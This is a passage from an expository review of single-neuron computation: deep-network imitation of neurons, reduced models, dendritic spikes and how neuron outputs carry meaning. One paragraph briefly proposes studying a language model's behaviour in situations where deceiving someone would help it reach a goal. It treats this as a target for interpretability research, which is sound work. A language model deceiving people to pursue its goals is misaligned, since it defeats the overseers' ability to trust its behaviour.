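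FCI = log₁₀(1000 · (1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(1000 · (1 − 0.9))

The denominator is 2. An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives an index of 1. Because the scale is logarithmic, doubling the error (1 − AUC) always adds about 0.15 to the index.

The human cells averaged 0.3803 and the rat cells 0.2244, which correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997. The network's error was therefore roughly twice as large for a typical human cell as for a typical rat cell. Layer 5 cells were more complex than layer 2/3 cells in the rat, but in humans layer 2/3 cells were more complex than those of layers 4 and 5.

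Both the shape of the cells and their synapses contributed to the difference. When Aizenbud and colleagues gave all 24 cells rat synapses, the human cells still scored higher on average, but by a smaller margin. Of 58 measurements of shape, the total surface area of the dendrites predicted the index best, accounting for 74 percent of its variance. The number of branches between forks accounted for only 29 percent. The preprint also reports that 23 measurements together explain the index completely, but with only 24 cells, almost any 23 measurements and a constant would do so.

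The human synapses differed from the rat ones mainly in having larger conductances and NMDA receptors that responded more steeply to voltage. (The steepness is the 0.077 in the magnesium block formula that Li and colleagues used.) Aizenbud and colleagues conclude that the steepness matters most, but their tests suggest a combined effect. Rat synapses with human steepness and human synapses with rat steepness each made cells only slightly more complex. Only the full set of human properties raised the index substantially.

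Human neurons seem to be harder to imitate than rat neurons regardless of the choice of network. The rankings stayed almost the same when the researchers tested some of the cells with two-layer and seven-layer networks. Shapira and colleagues compared one human and one rat cell from cortical layers 2 and 3, and the human cell was harder to imitate at every depth they tried. An older index, from *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, counts simultaneous, independent NMDA spikes without using an imitating network. This count is also higher in human cells.

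The required depth is less consistent across studies. *FCI neuron TCNs*, the data release for the PNAS paper, lists an AUC above 0.992 for every three-layer network. By the 2021 cut-off of 0.9910, three layers were enough for every cell in the study, including the most complex human ones. One of the rat layer 5 cells came from the same 2011 publication as the cell that had needed five to eight layers, and a three-layer network fitted it with an AUC of about 0.997.

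The two studies modeled their cells differently. Aizenbud and colleagues made the dendrites passive apart from the NMDA receptors, because well-tested models of human cells with active dendrites are rare. The studies also differed in their input patterns and NMDA receptors. The 2020 preprint gives a steepness of 0.08 for its rat cell, slightly above the value Li and colleagues used for human cells. The comparison between species leaves out the calcium spikes that Gidon and colleagues found in human dendrites, so it may miss part of what distinguishes human neurons.

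### What a single cell can be trained to do

A neuron that is hard to imitate might still do nothing useful, since a random scrambling of its inputs would also be hard to imitate. Some researchers have therefore tried to train single-neuron models on tasks.

Jones and Kording (2020), in *Can Single Neurons Solve MNIST?*, used a very abstract model of a neuron. Its dendrites form a binary tree in which each element computes a weighted sum of two inputs, applies a simple nonlinearity and passes the result towards the soma. A tree with 1,024 inputs, one for each pixel of a small image, has ten layers and 2,047 adjustable parameters. The model had to distinguish two classes of image, such as handwritten threes and fives. For each of seven collections of images, they chose the two classes that a linear classifier separated least accurately.

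The tree classified 92.2 percent of the handwritten digits correctly, compared with 87.5 percent for the linear classifier that represented a point neuron. It was also more accurate than the linear classifier on five of the other six datasets and about as accurate on the sixth. But a fully connected network with about as many parameters as the tree, with two hidden units and an output, reached 95.5 percent on the digits. That network had two layers and the tree had ten, so the number of layers is a poor guide to what a network can do when each element has only two inputs.

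Repeating the inputs, by having 32 copies of the tree each receive the whole image and feed one soma, raised accuracy on the digits to 96.4 percent, close to the 97.0 percent of a fully connected network of matching size. Real axons do make several synapses on the same neuron, but Jones and Kording cite an average of only about four.

*What can a neuron compute* (2026), a preprint by Aizenbud's group, trains a detailed simulation of a rat layer 5 cell. Training requires knowing how a small change in each synapse would alter the output, which is hard to calculate because the simulation consists of thousands of coupled equations. The method, called TwinProp, therefore uses a digital twin of the cell, an artificial network that imitates it with millisecond precision and is easy to differentiate.

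In outline, suppose that u_k(t) is the activity of input k, for example one pixel of an image, and W_ik is the strength of its synapse at site i on the tree. The site then receives

x_i(t) = Σ_k W_ik u_k(t)

Let L be the error on the task. By the chain rule, the effect of one synaptic strength on the error is

∂L/∂W_ik = Σ_t ( ∂L/∂x_i(t) ) · u_k(t)

The first factor measures how the error would change if site i received slightly more input at time t. Backpropagation, the standard method of training artificial networks, calculates it by working backwards through the twin. Only the synapses change. The twin's weights stay fixed because they represent the cell's anatomy and channels. Since a strength of zero means no synapse, the same procedure can determine where on the tree an input should connect. The researchers can then transfer the synapses to the detailed simulation and test whether it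 performs the task. Beniaguev had made a first attempt at this in the doctoral thesis *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, using exclusive-or as the task.

With TwinProp, the simulated cell classified images and sounds with high accuracy, well above that of a perceptron (a point neuron with a threshold) or a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It also computed randomly chosen Boolean functions and the parity of ten bits, which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are active and 0 otherwise.

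Parity is a hard test because changing any single input reverses the answer. Ten inputs have 1,024 patterns. A point neuron that outputs "odd" whenever five or more inputs are active classifies 638 of them correctly, or 62 percent, and no other choice of weights and threshold does better.

The researchers also trained the cell to compute exclusive-or, which amounts to two conjunctions joined by "or":

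(x and not y) or (y and not x)

In Poirazi's scheme for computing exclusive-or, each of two branches can compute one conjunction, and the soma fires when either is true. In a layer 5 cell, for example, tuft branches could compute one and basal branches the other. This scheme doesn't need the shrinking dendritic spikes that Gidon and colleagues described or the depolarization block that Li and colleagues found in their models. A neuron could compute exclusive-or in any of these ways, so we can't tell which mechanism it uses just by observing that it does.

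Removing NMDA receptors or other voltage-dependent channels markedly impaired the trained cell's performance, as did collapsing its dendritic structure. On harder tasks, the cell also used nonlinear responses across more of its dendritic tree. These results agree with the 2021 experiment and also show that the nonlinearities that make the cell hard to imitate can help it perform tasks.

### What "equivalent to a deep network" means

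The 2021 experiment tested how deep a network must be to imitate a model of a cortical neuron, and the result depended on what the model's builders had included. If Hay's model had included only AMPA receptors, one hidden layer would have been enough by the same procedure. Journalists and researchers sometimes say that a cortical neuron is equivalent to a deep network, but taken literally, this claims more than the experiment showed.

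The required depth also depends on the kind of network. Beniaguev and colleagues described their depth as an upper bound because they had searched only two families of networks and training might have missed a smaller solution. They thought the bound might be fairly tight, but later work has shown that it wasn't tight for network size.

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that convolutional networks were a poor match for the way a neuron handles time. A convolutional network has no memory, so at every millisecond it has to process the whole recent history again. A neuron carries traces of the past in its voltage and chemistry. The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron imitates this with a set of memory units, each of which follows a rule that can be simplified to

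m(t) = κ · m(t − 1) + (1 − κ) · Δm(t), with κ = e^(−Δt/τ)

Here m(t) is the value of the memory unit, Δm(t) is a proposed new value, Δt is the time step, and τ sets how fast the old value fades. With τ at 25 milliseconds and Δt at 1 millisecond, κ is 0.96, so each step keeps 96 percent of the old value. A small network with one hidden layer calculates the proposed values from the current synaptic input and the previous values of all the memory units.

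Spieler and colleagues trained this model on the data Beniaguev and colleagues had released. A variant called Branch-ELM first adds up the inputs from neighbouring synapses, as if they lay on one branch, then passes the sums to the hidden layer. They also trained an LSTM, a standard type of recurrent network with internal memory. All four networks below reached the 2021 cut-off on the same simulated cell.

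| Imitating network | How it handles the past | Adjustable parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Processes a window of past input at every step | About 10 million |
| LSTM | Gated memory | 266,000 |
| ELM neuron | Leaky memory | 53,000 |
| Branch-ELM neuron | Leaky memory, inputs summed by branch | 8,000 |

An even smaller Branch-ELM, with 15 memory units and 5,329 parameters, scored above 0.9915. By default, the model has two hidden units for every memory unit, which would give it 45 internal elements, compared with 896 in the seven-layer network. The popular ratio of a thousand units to one neuron therefore reflects the convolutional network's lack of memory as well as the neuron's complexity.

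The depth of an ELM neuron can fairly be counted as either one layer or 153. Within one millisecond the input passes through one hidden layer, but the results feed back, so over 153 milliseconds a signal can pass through that layer 153 times.

The smaller models still treat the cell as more complex than a point neuron. When Spieler and colleagues removed the hidden layer, accuracy fell significantly, and good predictions required between 10 and 20 memory units, more than most simplified neuron models have. The success of Branch-ELM suggests that adding up inputs within a branch loses little, provided the branches then interact nonlinearly. This is close to the two-layer model of Poirazi and colleagues, with memory added.

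Ma, Li and Zhou (2023), in *Mapping Biological Neuron Dynamics into an Interpretable Two-layer Artificial Neural Network*, kept the network shallow by letting inputs multiply. Their first layer converts the activity of synapse i into a voltage curve v_i(t), which rises and decays as a real synaptic response does. The second layer computes

v(t) = Σ_i v_i(t) + Σ_j Σ_(k<j) a_jk v_j(t) v_k(t) + v₀

where the coefficient a_jk describes how synapses j and k affect each other and v₀ is a constant. The network predicts a spike when v(t) crosses a threshold, and an added term lowers the voltage afterwards. A product does work that would otherwise take an extra layer. If two inputs each produce a voltage of 1 and their coefficient is −2, then either input alone gives 1 and both together give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which is exclusive-or.

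Ma and colleagues tested the network mainly on a simulated layer 2/3 cell with 749 synapses, which make about 280,000 pairs. With NMDA receptors present, the network explained 93 percent of the variance in the voltage below threshold. Within a tolerance of 10 milliseconds, 82 percent of the spikes it predicted were real, and it predicted 78 percent of the real spikes. The seven-layer convolutional network explained 94 percent of the variance on the same cell, but its corresponding figures for spikes were 58 and 60 percent, so the ranking of imitating networks can change with the measure of success. Ma and colleagues did not apply the 0.9910 cut-off, so their result doesn't show that two layers would have passed the 2021 test.

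The coefficients a_jk also matched the interactions that Ma and colleagues measured by activating pairs of synapses in the simulated cell. The coefficients can therefore be interpreted as properties of the cell. The millions of weights in a convolutional network are harder to interpret this way.

The word "equivalent" is also misleading because a neuron that takes seven layers to imitate can't necessarily learn everything a seven-layer network can. A seven-layer network can learn many functions because all its weights can change. In the network that imitates a neuron, most of the weights represent the shape of the dendritic tree and the ion channels in it. Beniaguev and colleagues point out that learning in the cell would mainly change the synapses, which correspond to the first layer, although the strength of whole branches may change too.

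None of the imitation experiments deals with what a neuron's output stands for. The inputs were random, so they contained no objects, such as cats or cars, for a spike to represent. The imitating network, whatever its depth, had to predict only whether the cell would fire and the voltage at its soma. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) builds networks from ELM neurons, each of which also outputs a single number, however many memory units it has. The experiments support the premise that a neuron computes a complicated function of its inputs, but not the further premise that its output must therefore stand for several things.

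The trained cells are more relevant to that question because their outputs have a meaning, such as "odd" or "this is a three". But the researchers chose that meaning, and training adjusted the synapses until the output matched it. Backpropagation needs an error signal for every synapse. Spieler and colleagues also used it, but they note that it is not considered biologically plausible and warn against drawing conclusions from their results about what individual cortical neurons can learn.

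Living neurons can at least perform some computations of this kind. Techno-Science's *Biological neurons are more skilled at logic than expected* describes an experiment in which French laboratories stimulated single cells with glutamate released by laser beams. The cells succeeded at a task that no point neuron can solve, which was to respond only when inputs representing shapes arrived together with inputs representing colours. Because lasers released the glutamate, not other neurons, the experimenters decided which inputs counted as a shape and which as a colour.

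## When a simpler description of a neuron is enough

The imitation experiments gave simulated cells random input, and the training experiments gave them input designed by researchers. Both kinds of experiment measure what a neuron can do. A neuron's input in a living animal may bring out only part of that ability, in which case a much simpler description could predict its output.

### One nonlinearity for the whole tree

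Much laboratory work on dendrites activates a few dozen synapses on an otherwise quiet cell. In *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions*, Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2018) showed that such tests can badly mislead. They simulated several versions of a layer 2/3 pyramidal cell with different ratios of NMDA to AMPA conductance. When up to 40 neighbouring synapses were active one after another, one version amplified the combined input and another dampened it. When hundreds of synapses stayed active, as in a living brain, the voltages of these versions rose and fell almost in step. Conversely, two versions responded alike to the short test but very differently to sustained input, because only one had NMDA receptors that weaken with repeated use.

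Experimenters could not record every input to a neuron in a living animal. Ujfalussy and colleagues therefore adjusted the simulated input until the voltage in the model's dendrites behaved as it does in recordings from the visual cortex of living mice. They divided the excitatory synapses into 13 groups, each with its own part of the tree and its own preferred stimulus orientation. The synapses in a group switched together between rates of about 5 and 20 activations per second. Such clustering makes dendritic spikes more likely, so the input was not chosen to make the cell behave simply.

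They then fitted a family of models to the voltage at the soma. One of the simplest can be written as

v(t) = v₀ + c · s( Σ_i w_i u_i(t) − θ )

where u_i(t) is the recent activity of synapse i, smoothed over time, w_i is its weight, s is a sigmoid with threshold θ, and v₀ and c set the baseline and the scale. This is a point neuron with some memory of its input. The largest model in the main comparison had 23 subunits in six layers, laid out like the branches of the cell, each with its own sigmoid. The researchers had switched off the soma's mechanism for producing action potentials, so the single sigmoid in the small model summarizes what happens in the dendrites.

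That small model explained about 90 percent of the variance in the voltage on held-out data, and the model with 23 subunits explained 91.5 percent. Even a weighted sum without a sigmoid explained about 90 percent. When the researchers varied the rate, synchrony and clustering of the input beyond the realistic range, the weighted sum still explained at least 80 percent, and extra layers added at most 2 percent.

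The results differ somewhat by cell type. For a simulated granule cell, a small neuron of the cerebellum, a weighted sum explained 95 percent of the variance. Adding subunits helped more for a pyramidal cell from CA1, the region that Poirazi and colleagues modelled. One subunit explained just over 90 percent of its variance and five explained more than 95 percent, which roughly halves the remaining error.

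The dendritic channels in the layer 2/3 cell still had a large effect, mostly by changing the weight and duration of each input in a sum. When Ujfalussy and colleagues removed them, including the NMDA receptors, the best-fitting model changed drastically because each excitatory input had a smaller and briefer effect at the soma.

The fit also improved when each input could reach the soma by both a fast and a slow route, each with its own sigmoid, and this helped more than going from one subunit to 23. The two routes roughly matched the fast AMPA and slower NMDA receptors. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* points out that most earlier models, including those based on deep networks, gave each synapse only one route. The point neuron's lack of a second timescale seems to matter more than its lack of branches, at least for this cell.

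All these percentages describe voltage below the firing threshold, where small errors can matter. If the voltage has a standard deviation of 4 millivolts, a model that explains 90 percent of the variance leaves an error of √0.1 × 4, or about 1.3 millivolts. A difference of that size can determine whether a cell close to threshold fires. Ma and colleagues compared two networks that predicted voltage about equally well but spikes very unequally, so a model that predicts voltage well may not predict spikes well. Ujfalussy and colleagues could predict spike times only with limited precision, and they attribute most of the unexplained variance to sodium spikes in the dendrites.

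### A weighted count of synapses

In *Network-neuron interactions underlying sensory responses of layer 5 pyramidal tract neurons*, Bast, Fruengel and colleagues (2024) predicted the action potentials themselves. The neurons they modeled carry signals out of the barrel cortex, the part of a rat's brain that receives touch from the whiskers. They began with seven detailed models based on the shapes of five neurons recorded in living rats. They placed each model at 81 positions in a simulation of the surrounding cortex and ran 1,000 trials per position for each of nine whiskers. They set how often each type of input neuron fired using recordings from anaesthetized rats, made while an experimenter moved one whisker. The models' ion channels derive from the same 2011 model by Hay and others that Beniaguev and colleagues needed a seven-layer network to imitate.

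Bast and colleagues then searched for a summary of the synaptic input that would predict a spike. They sorted active synapses by time, in steps of 1 millisecond going back 80 milliseconds, by distance from the soma, in steps of 50 micrometres, and by whether they excite or inhibit. Knowing which type of neuron an input came from did not improve the predictions. The summary they settled on is a weighted count:

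N(t) = Σ_z Σ_τ [ n_E(z, t − τ) · a_E(z) · b_E(τ) + n_I(z, t − τ) · a_I(z) · b_I(τ) ]

Here n_E(z, t − τ) is the number of excitatory synapses at distance z that were active τ milliseconds before time t. The weight a_E(z) depends on distance and b_E(τ) on time, and the terms marked I do the same for inhibitory synapses. The probability of a spike is then

P(t) = f( N(t) − p(t − t_last) )

where f is a rising curve, t_last is the time of the cell's previous spike, and p is a penalty that is large just after a spike and fades away.

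Excitatory synapses count most if they were active about 4 milliseconds earlier, and inhibitory synapses if they were active about 9 milliseconds earlier. Weights fall with distance from the soma and are close to zero at 500 micrometres. For example, if an excitatory synapse has a weight of 1 at the soma and half that at 250 micrometres, ten synapses active at the best moment add 10 to the count at the soma, 5 at 250 micrometres, and almost nothing in the distant tuft.

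For the first cell, the count alone predicted spikes with an AUC of 0.949, and adding the penalty raised this to 0.990. Both sets of weights were needed for that score. The AUC fell to 0.955 when all synapses within 500 micrometres counted equally, and to 0.959 when all synapses active in the last 50 milliseconds counted equally.

### What the 97 percent measures

Across seven cells, the reduced and detailed models agreed in an average of 90.9 percent of trials on whether the cell fired at least once within 25 milliseconds of the whisker's movement. Agreement ranged from 85.0 to 96.7 percent. Summaries of this work give its accuracy as 97 percent, which is the rounded result for the best cell, the one on which the team developed the method.

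An accuracy like this is hard to judge without knowing how often the cell fires. A rule that always predicts "no spike" is right in every trial where the cell doesn't fire. If the cell fires in 10 percent of trials, that rule is 90 percent accurate, which is about the average for the seven reduced models, but if the cell fires in 40 percent, the rule is only 60 percent accurate.

In one cell, 179 of 1,000 trials included a calcium spike in the dendrites, and the soma fired in 87 percent of those. The reduced model's predictions of whether the soma would fire were right in 86 percent of the trials with a calcium spike and 90 percent of the others. Bast and colleagues treat these accuracies as equal, but a model that always predicted firing would have done just as well in the trials with calcium spikes.

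The AUC is more informative because it does not depend on how often the cell fires. At the peak of the response, the seven models scored between 0.93 and 0.998, where guessing would score 0.5. The reduced models also reproduced how the probability of a response varied between whiskers, positions and cells, with a correlation of 0.97. These results all compare the models with the detailed simulation. The models' average responses to the nine whiskers had a correlation of 0.77 with recordings from living rats.

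As in the layer 2/3 cell, NMDA receptors were active and important. Removing them made the cell respond less often, narrowed the time window and reduced the weights of distant synapses. It also made the remaining behaviour almost perfectly predictable (AUC 0.99999). So the receptors add something that a weighted count misses, but under this input the weights can account for most of their effect.

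A point neuron with distance-based weights and a short memory predicts well whether a cell in an anaesthetized rat responds to a touch on one whisker. The argument from method assumes that neuroscientists were wrong to treat the neuron as simple, and this result qualifies that premise.

### Bursts and waking animals

The reduced model predicts whether a cell fires but not how many times. Bast and colleagues state that it cannot account for bursts and doubt that such simple models would work in general. Meulemeester, Bast and colleagues, from the same group, repeat in *An in silico framework for dissecting the mechanistic origins* (2026) that the right formula may change with the condition, the cell and the surrounding network.

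Bursts matter more when the animal is awake. In *High-frequency burst spiking in layer 5 thick-tufted pyramids*, De Kock, Pie and colleagues (2021) recorded from awake rats as they moved their whiskers against an object. They counted spikes no more than 10 milliseconds apart as a burst. Touch increased bursting in 7 of 17 cells of the type that Bast and colleagues modelled, but in only 3 of 50 other excitatory cells. The bursts carried information about touch that the number of spikes did not. *Dendritic calcium spikes are clearly detectable at the cortical surface* reports that calcium spikes, which are closely linked to bursts, are easier to evoke in an awake brain than in an anaesthetized one.

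But not every burst depends on a calcium spike. Bast, Guest and colleagues (2025), in *Thalamus enables active dendritic coupling of inputs arriving at different cortical layers*, used a puff of air to move many whiskers at once in anaesthetized rats. The cells responded with one spike in 89 percent of cases, two in 8 percent and three in 3 percent. In simulations, making the apical dendrite passive eliminated the three-spike bursts but not the pairs. De Kock and colleagues counted pairs as bursts, so their result alone doesn't show that calcium spikes became more frequent during touch.

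The simulations also suggest where the third spike comes from. Synapses from the thalamus, which relays touch to the cortex, cluster near the part of the apical dendrite where calcium spikes begin. Their input is too weak to start a calcium spike alone, but it brings the dendrite close enough to threshold that other inputs can trigger one. Whether this happens depends partly on how active the dendrite was before the touch. *How the brain merges sensory input with context*, from the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior, reports that the team later confirmed the mechanism in living rats by activating the thalamic synapses with light. The same thalamic signal produced one spike by itself and three when it coincided with ongoing input.

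Researchers still dispute how often dendrites act on their own in waking animals. *High and asymmetric somato-dendritic coupling of V1 layer 5 neurons* found that the soma and dendrites of cells in the visual cortex stayed closely coupled whether or not the animal was moving or seeing a stimulus. Close coupling leaves less room for branches to act independently. Fogel and Ujfalussy (2026) write in *Analysis of dendritic input currents during place field dynamics* that the contribution of dendritic currents to a neuron's output in the living brain is still not fully understood.

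### One condition at a time

One of the reduced model's authors, who is moving into AI safety, has since argued from it that a description of a complex system can be accurate, easy to interpret or general, but usually only two of these at once. A deep network that imitates a neuron under all inputs is hard to interpret, while the weighted count is easy to interpret but not general. On this view, researchers who worry about deception could look for the simplest rule that predicts a language model's behaviour when deceiving someone would help it reach a goal, without explaining everything else the model does. The author also suggests studying how inputs lead to outputs before cataloguing parts, since seven cells with different shapes and channels performed much the same computation.

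Artificial networks suit this method because researchers can record everything inside them, but choosing the condition is harder. An experimenter who moves a whisker knows the condition is "one whisker moved", but a situation in which deception would be advantageous may be difficult to recognize in advance. A reduced model also does not indicate when the condition has changed. Given a burst, the weighted count would still predict a response but get the number of spikes wrong. Descriptions of artificial units can fail similarly on new data. The author is unsure how well the method will transfer, and allows that some behaviours may have no simple description even under one condition.

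### Circuits made of point neurons

Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, defend simple models on a larger scale. Models without dendrites have explained how the cerebellum is wired, how dopamine neurons signal reward, and how a ring of neurons tracks a fly's heading. They distinguish biological details that constrain which algorithm a brain can use from details that only help it run the algorithm, and guess that dendrites are mostly the second kind.

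Two details they do consider important are that firing rates cannot be negative and that firing costs energy. A small calculation shows how these can give a point neuron a single, readable meaning. Let two neurons represent two independent quantities, a and b, each anywhere between −1 and 1. If each neuron represents one quantity, their rates can be

a + 1 and b + 1

The added 1 keeps the rates from going below zero, and the average total is 2. The neurons could instead each mix the two quantities:

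(a + b)/√2 + √2 and (a − b)/√2 + √2

These rates carry the same information and vary as much overall, but their average total is now 2√2, or about 2.8. A system that saves energy will therefore tend to represent one quantity per neuron.

Mixing a and b in each neuron is inefficient here because both can be extreme at once. If |a| + |b| never exceeded 1, the mixed neurons would need an added constant of only 1/√2 each, about 1.4 in total, and mixing would be more efficient than keeping a and b separate. So whether a neuron's output has one meaning can depend on the statistics of what it represents, even when its arithmetic stays the same.

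The success of these circuit models does not show that single cells are simple, because a network of point neurons can reproduce the work of a dendritic tree by using more elements. A few point neurons together can compute exclusive-or, for example. If such a network behaves like a brain area, several of its elements may be doing what one real neuron does alone. Whittington and Dorrell note that many kinds of network can solve the same task in many ways, and call their thesis "a long way from substantiated". Their evidence comes mostly from areas such as the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, and they say that much more work is needed for vision, where the algorithm is unknown.

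Their claim concerns which algorithm the brain uses, so it is also compatible with complex cells. To test whether a particular cell is simple, researchers must give a point neuron the same synaptic input as the cell and compare the outputs, as Bast and colleagues did in simulation for one whisker at a time.

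## What a biological neuron's output tells other cells

The cell with inputs a, b, c and d fires when a and b are active together or when c and d are. If a face seen from the front activates a and b, and the same face in profile activates c and d, the cell's output stands for one feature, the face. If the smell of coffee activates c and d instead, the output stands for two unrelated features, although the cell's branches, thresholds and arithmetic are the same.

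Other cells receive only the action potentials. What they can conclude from a spike depends on how often each pattern occurs. If the face and the smell never occur together, then

P(face | spike) = P(ab) / (P(ab) + P(cd))

If a neuron responds equally to a face and a smell, what its spikes indicate depends on how often each occurs. When the two are equally common, the face causes only half of the spikes. When the smell is nine times rarer, the face causes 90 percent of them, and "face" is a good label for the cell, except in places where the smell is more common.

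Premise L4 of the argument from likeness is that if an element performs a complicated computation, its output stands for several things. Experimenters can test this by comparing a cell's inputs with its output, or by disabling its dendrites. If L4 were true, disabling the dendrites should tend to make the output less ambiguous.

### Many inputs, one preferred orientation

Many neurons in the visual cortex fire mostly for stripes of one orientation. In 2010, Jia, Rochefort and colleagues mapped the inputs to such cells in *Dendritic organization of sensory input to cortical neurons in vivo*. They filled layer 2/3 neurons of anaesthetized mice with a dye that brightens when calcium enters, and held each cell at about −70 millivolts so that it couldn't fire. When stripes drifted across the animal's view, spots a few micrometres long lit up on the dendrites. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors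 dimmed these spots, which indicated that they came from active synapses.

The spots on a single cell preferred different orientations. Across 17 cells, 72 percent of the 102 spots were strongly tuned. Neighbouring spots had different preferences in nine of the ten stretches of branch that the researchers compared, and spots with the same preference were scattered over the dendritic tree.

A common measure of tuning is the orientation selectivity index,

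OSI = (R_pref − R_orth) / (R_pref + R_orth)

where R_pref is the response to the preferred orientation and R_orth the response to stripes at right angles to it. An index of 0 means no preference between the two, and 1 means no response at all to the second. The firing of six sharply tuned cells averaged 0.79, and that of six broadly tuned cells 0.29. Yet the input spots averaged 0.60 in the first group and 0.59 in the second. The difference in output must therefore come from how the cells combined their inputs, perhaps with help from inhibitory synapses, which this method doesn't reveal.

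The combination can be simple. Suppose that the preferred stripes raise the voltage at the soma by 12 millivolts, stripes at right angles raise it by 8, and the cell fires when the rise reaches 10. The voltage has an index of (12 − 8)/(12 + 8) = 0.2, but the firing has an index of 1, because only the preferred stripes cross the threshold. Jia and colleagues saw this contrast in all six sharply tuned cells, where the voltage below threshold was only broadly tuned. They concluded that the cells add up widely scattered inputs, as a point neuron could, and found no need for dendritic spikes.

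The method may have hidden the dendritic spikes, however. In *Dendritic spikes enhance stimulus selectivity in cortical neurons in vivo* (2013), Smith, Smith and colleagues attached electrodes to the dendrites of layer 2/3 cells in the same part of the mouse cortex. In both lightly anaesthetized and awake mice, moving stripes set off rapid bursts of sodium spikes more than 75 micrometres from the soma, and most of these spikes began in the dendrite. A burst of four or five spikes raised calcium at the soma no more than a single action potential did. The bursts became rarer when the researchers made the dendrite's voltage more negative, so holding a cell at −70 millivolts, as Jia and colleagues did, would suppress many of them.

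To test whether the dendritic events affect the cell's output, Smith and colleagues put MK-801, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors from inside the cell, into an electrode at the soma. The drug spread slowly through the dendrites, so they could compare each cell's early responses with its later ones. In five cells, the selectivity index of firing fell from 0.82 early in the recording to 0.45 later. By the formula above, a cell with an index of 0.82 fires about ten times as much for its preferred orientation as for the one at right angles, and a cell with an index of 0.45 fires about 2.6 times as much. In ten cells, making the voltage more negative also weakened its tuning below the firing threshold, without changing the preferred orientation.

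Five cells is a small sample, and MK-801 blocks all current through a cell's NMDA receptors, not just the current in dendritic spikes. But the change counts against L4, because the cells' output became less specific when the drug disabled part of the mechanism that makes a neuron hard to imitate.

### Different routes to the same meaning

A cell can also respond to very different images that have one thing in common. The best-known example is the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", which Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported in 2005. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a case of remarkably specific tuning that holds across viewpoints and contexts. Such a neuron resembles an ab/cd cell that responds to a great many patterns, all produced by the same person.

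Photographs of one person can have very little in common point by point, so the function from image to firing must be complicated. The example shows that a complicated path from stimulus to spike can still end in an output that one name describes well. It doesn't show what the neuron's own dendrites contribute, because cells earlier in the visual pathway compute much of that function. Experimenters also can't rule out that the neuron responds to stimuli they never presented.

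Gable, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Tuft Dendrite Spikes Are Accompanied by Selective Input From Distinct Functional Networks*, looked for different routes within single dendritic trees. They simultaneously imaged active synapses and calcium signals in the tufts of layer 5 neurons while mice licked in a cued direction. Around the time of a dendritic spike, synaptic activity rose for hundreds of milliseconds, and this rise was highly specific to the dendrite that spiked. Different dendrites therefore seem to respond to different networks of cells.

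Over longer periods, however, Gable and colleagues also found that the inputs most closely associated with dendritic spikes tended to be active together and to be selective for similar features of behaviour. Separate branches may therefore contribute related messages, such as two views of a face, rather than unrelated ones, such as a face and a smell. The recordings concern the inputs that accompany dendritic spikes, so what the cells signal to others as a result is still an inference.

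### Mixtures of touch, movement and cues

According to research reviewed in *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* (Scheib, Newman and colleagues, 2026), spikes in the tuft of a layer 5 cell in sensory cortex can make the cell's response to a stimulus depend on context. One experiment on this question used mice that felt for an object with their whiskers. Because a whisker sweeps back and forth, the brain has to combine the touch with the whisker's position at that moment to work out where the object is.

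Researchers imaged layer 5 cells in the whisker cortex of these mice and found that the activity of single cells depended on both the angle of the whisker and its phase in the sweep. They then used a light-sensitive protein to silence the tufts selectively. In 200 cells, silencing them weakened the preference for particular object locations, and the population represented location less well. The mice also became worse at adjusting their whisking when the object moved.

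The experiment supports the idea that active dendrites produce mixed selectivity, since the cells combined a sensory signal with a motor one. But "touch while the whisker is here" amounts to "object at this place", which is a single feature and a useful one. Silencing the tufts made the cells less mixed and less selective at once. (It also made them respond less overall, which may explain part of the loss.)

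The range of situations a spike can indicate depends largely on the logical operation that produces it. Requiring both a and b on one branch narrows that range, because fewer situations satisfy both conditions, while a soma that fires in response to either of two branches widens it. Dendritic spikes that detect coincidences mainly narrow the range, so they don't generally tend to make a neuron's output ambiguous.

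Scheib and colleagues studied the premotor cortex, where the mixture is harder to describe as one feature. They trained 22 mice to hear a sound, wait for a "go" cue, and then lick to the left or right. They imaged the tufts and the somas of layer 5 cells on alternate days. To separate the effects of the go cue and the movement, they modelled the activity around the cue as the sum of two responses, one time-locked to the cue and the other to the tongue's first contact with a spout.

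| Activity just after the go cue, relative to a baseline of 1 | Tuft dendrites | Somas |
|---|---|---|
| Locked to the cue | 2.78 | 2.58 |
| Locked to contact | 1.15 | 2.02 |

The tufts' value for contact did not differ significantly from baseline. The somas thus reflected both the cue and the action, while the tufts reflected mainly the cue. Input about the action presumably reaches the soma by another route, such as the basal dendrites.

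This is better evidence for an output with several meanings, but it comes from averages. Scheib and colleagues imaged the tuft and soma in separate sessions, so they compared populations rather than the two compartments of one cell at the same moment. The average could contain both signals even if some cells mainly follow the cue and others mainly follow the action.

### Two signals in one train of spikes

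Layer 5 cells can fire single spikes or bursts, and bursts become more likely when input to the apical dendrite coincides with firing at the soma. *Burst Ensemble Multiplexing*, a simulation study constrained by experimental data, proposes that a group of these cells can transmit dendritic and somatic inputs at the same time while keeping them distinct, which is called multiplexing. On the classical view, each cell blends the two inputs into one firing rate.

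The code counts events. An event is either an isolated spike or a whole burst, and the group's activity then has two measures:

event rate = (isolated spikes + bursts) / (number of cells × time)

burst fraction = bursts / (isolated spikes + bursts)

*Self-organization of a doubly asynchronous irregular network state for spikes and bursts* describes the hypothesis that the event rate represents the input to the somas and the burst fraction represents the input to the dendrites.

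Suppose 1,000 cells produce 50 events in 10 milliseconds, of which 20 are bursts of two spikes and 30 are single spikes. The event rate is 5 per second per cell, the burst fraction is 40 percent, and the group fires 30 + 40 = 70 spikes. At another moment, the group produces 56 events in the same length of time, of which 14 are bursts. The burst fraction is now 25 percent, but the total is again 42 + 28 = 70 spikes. An observer who counts only spikes can't tell the two moments apart, even though the first has weaker input to the somas and stronger input to the dendrites.

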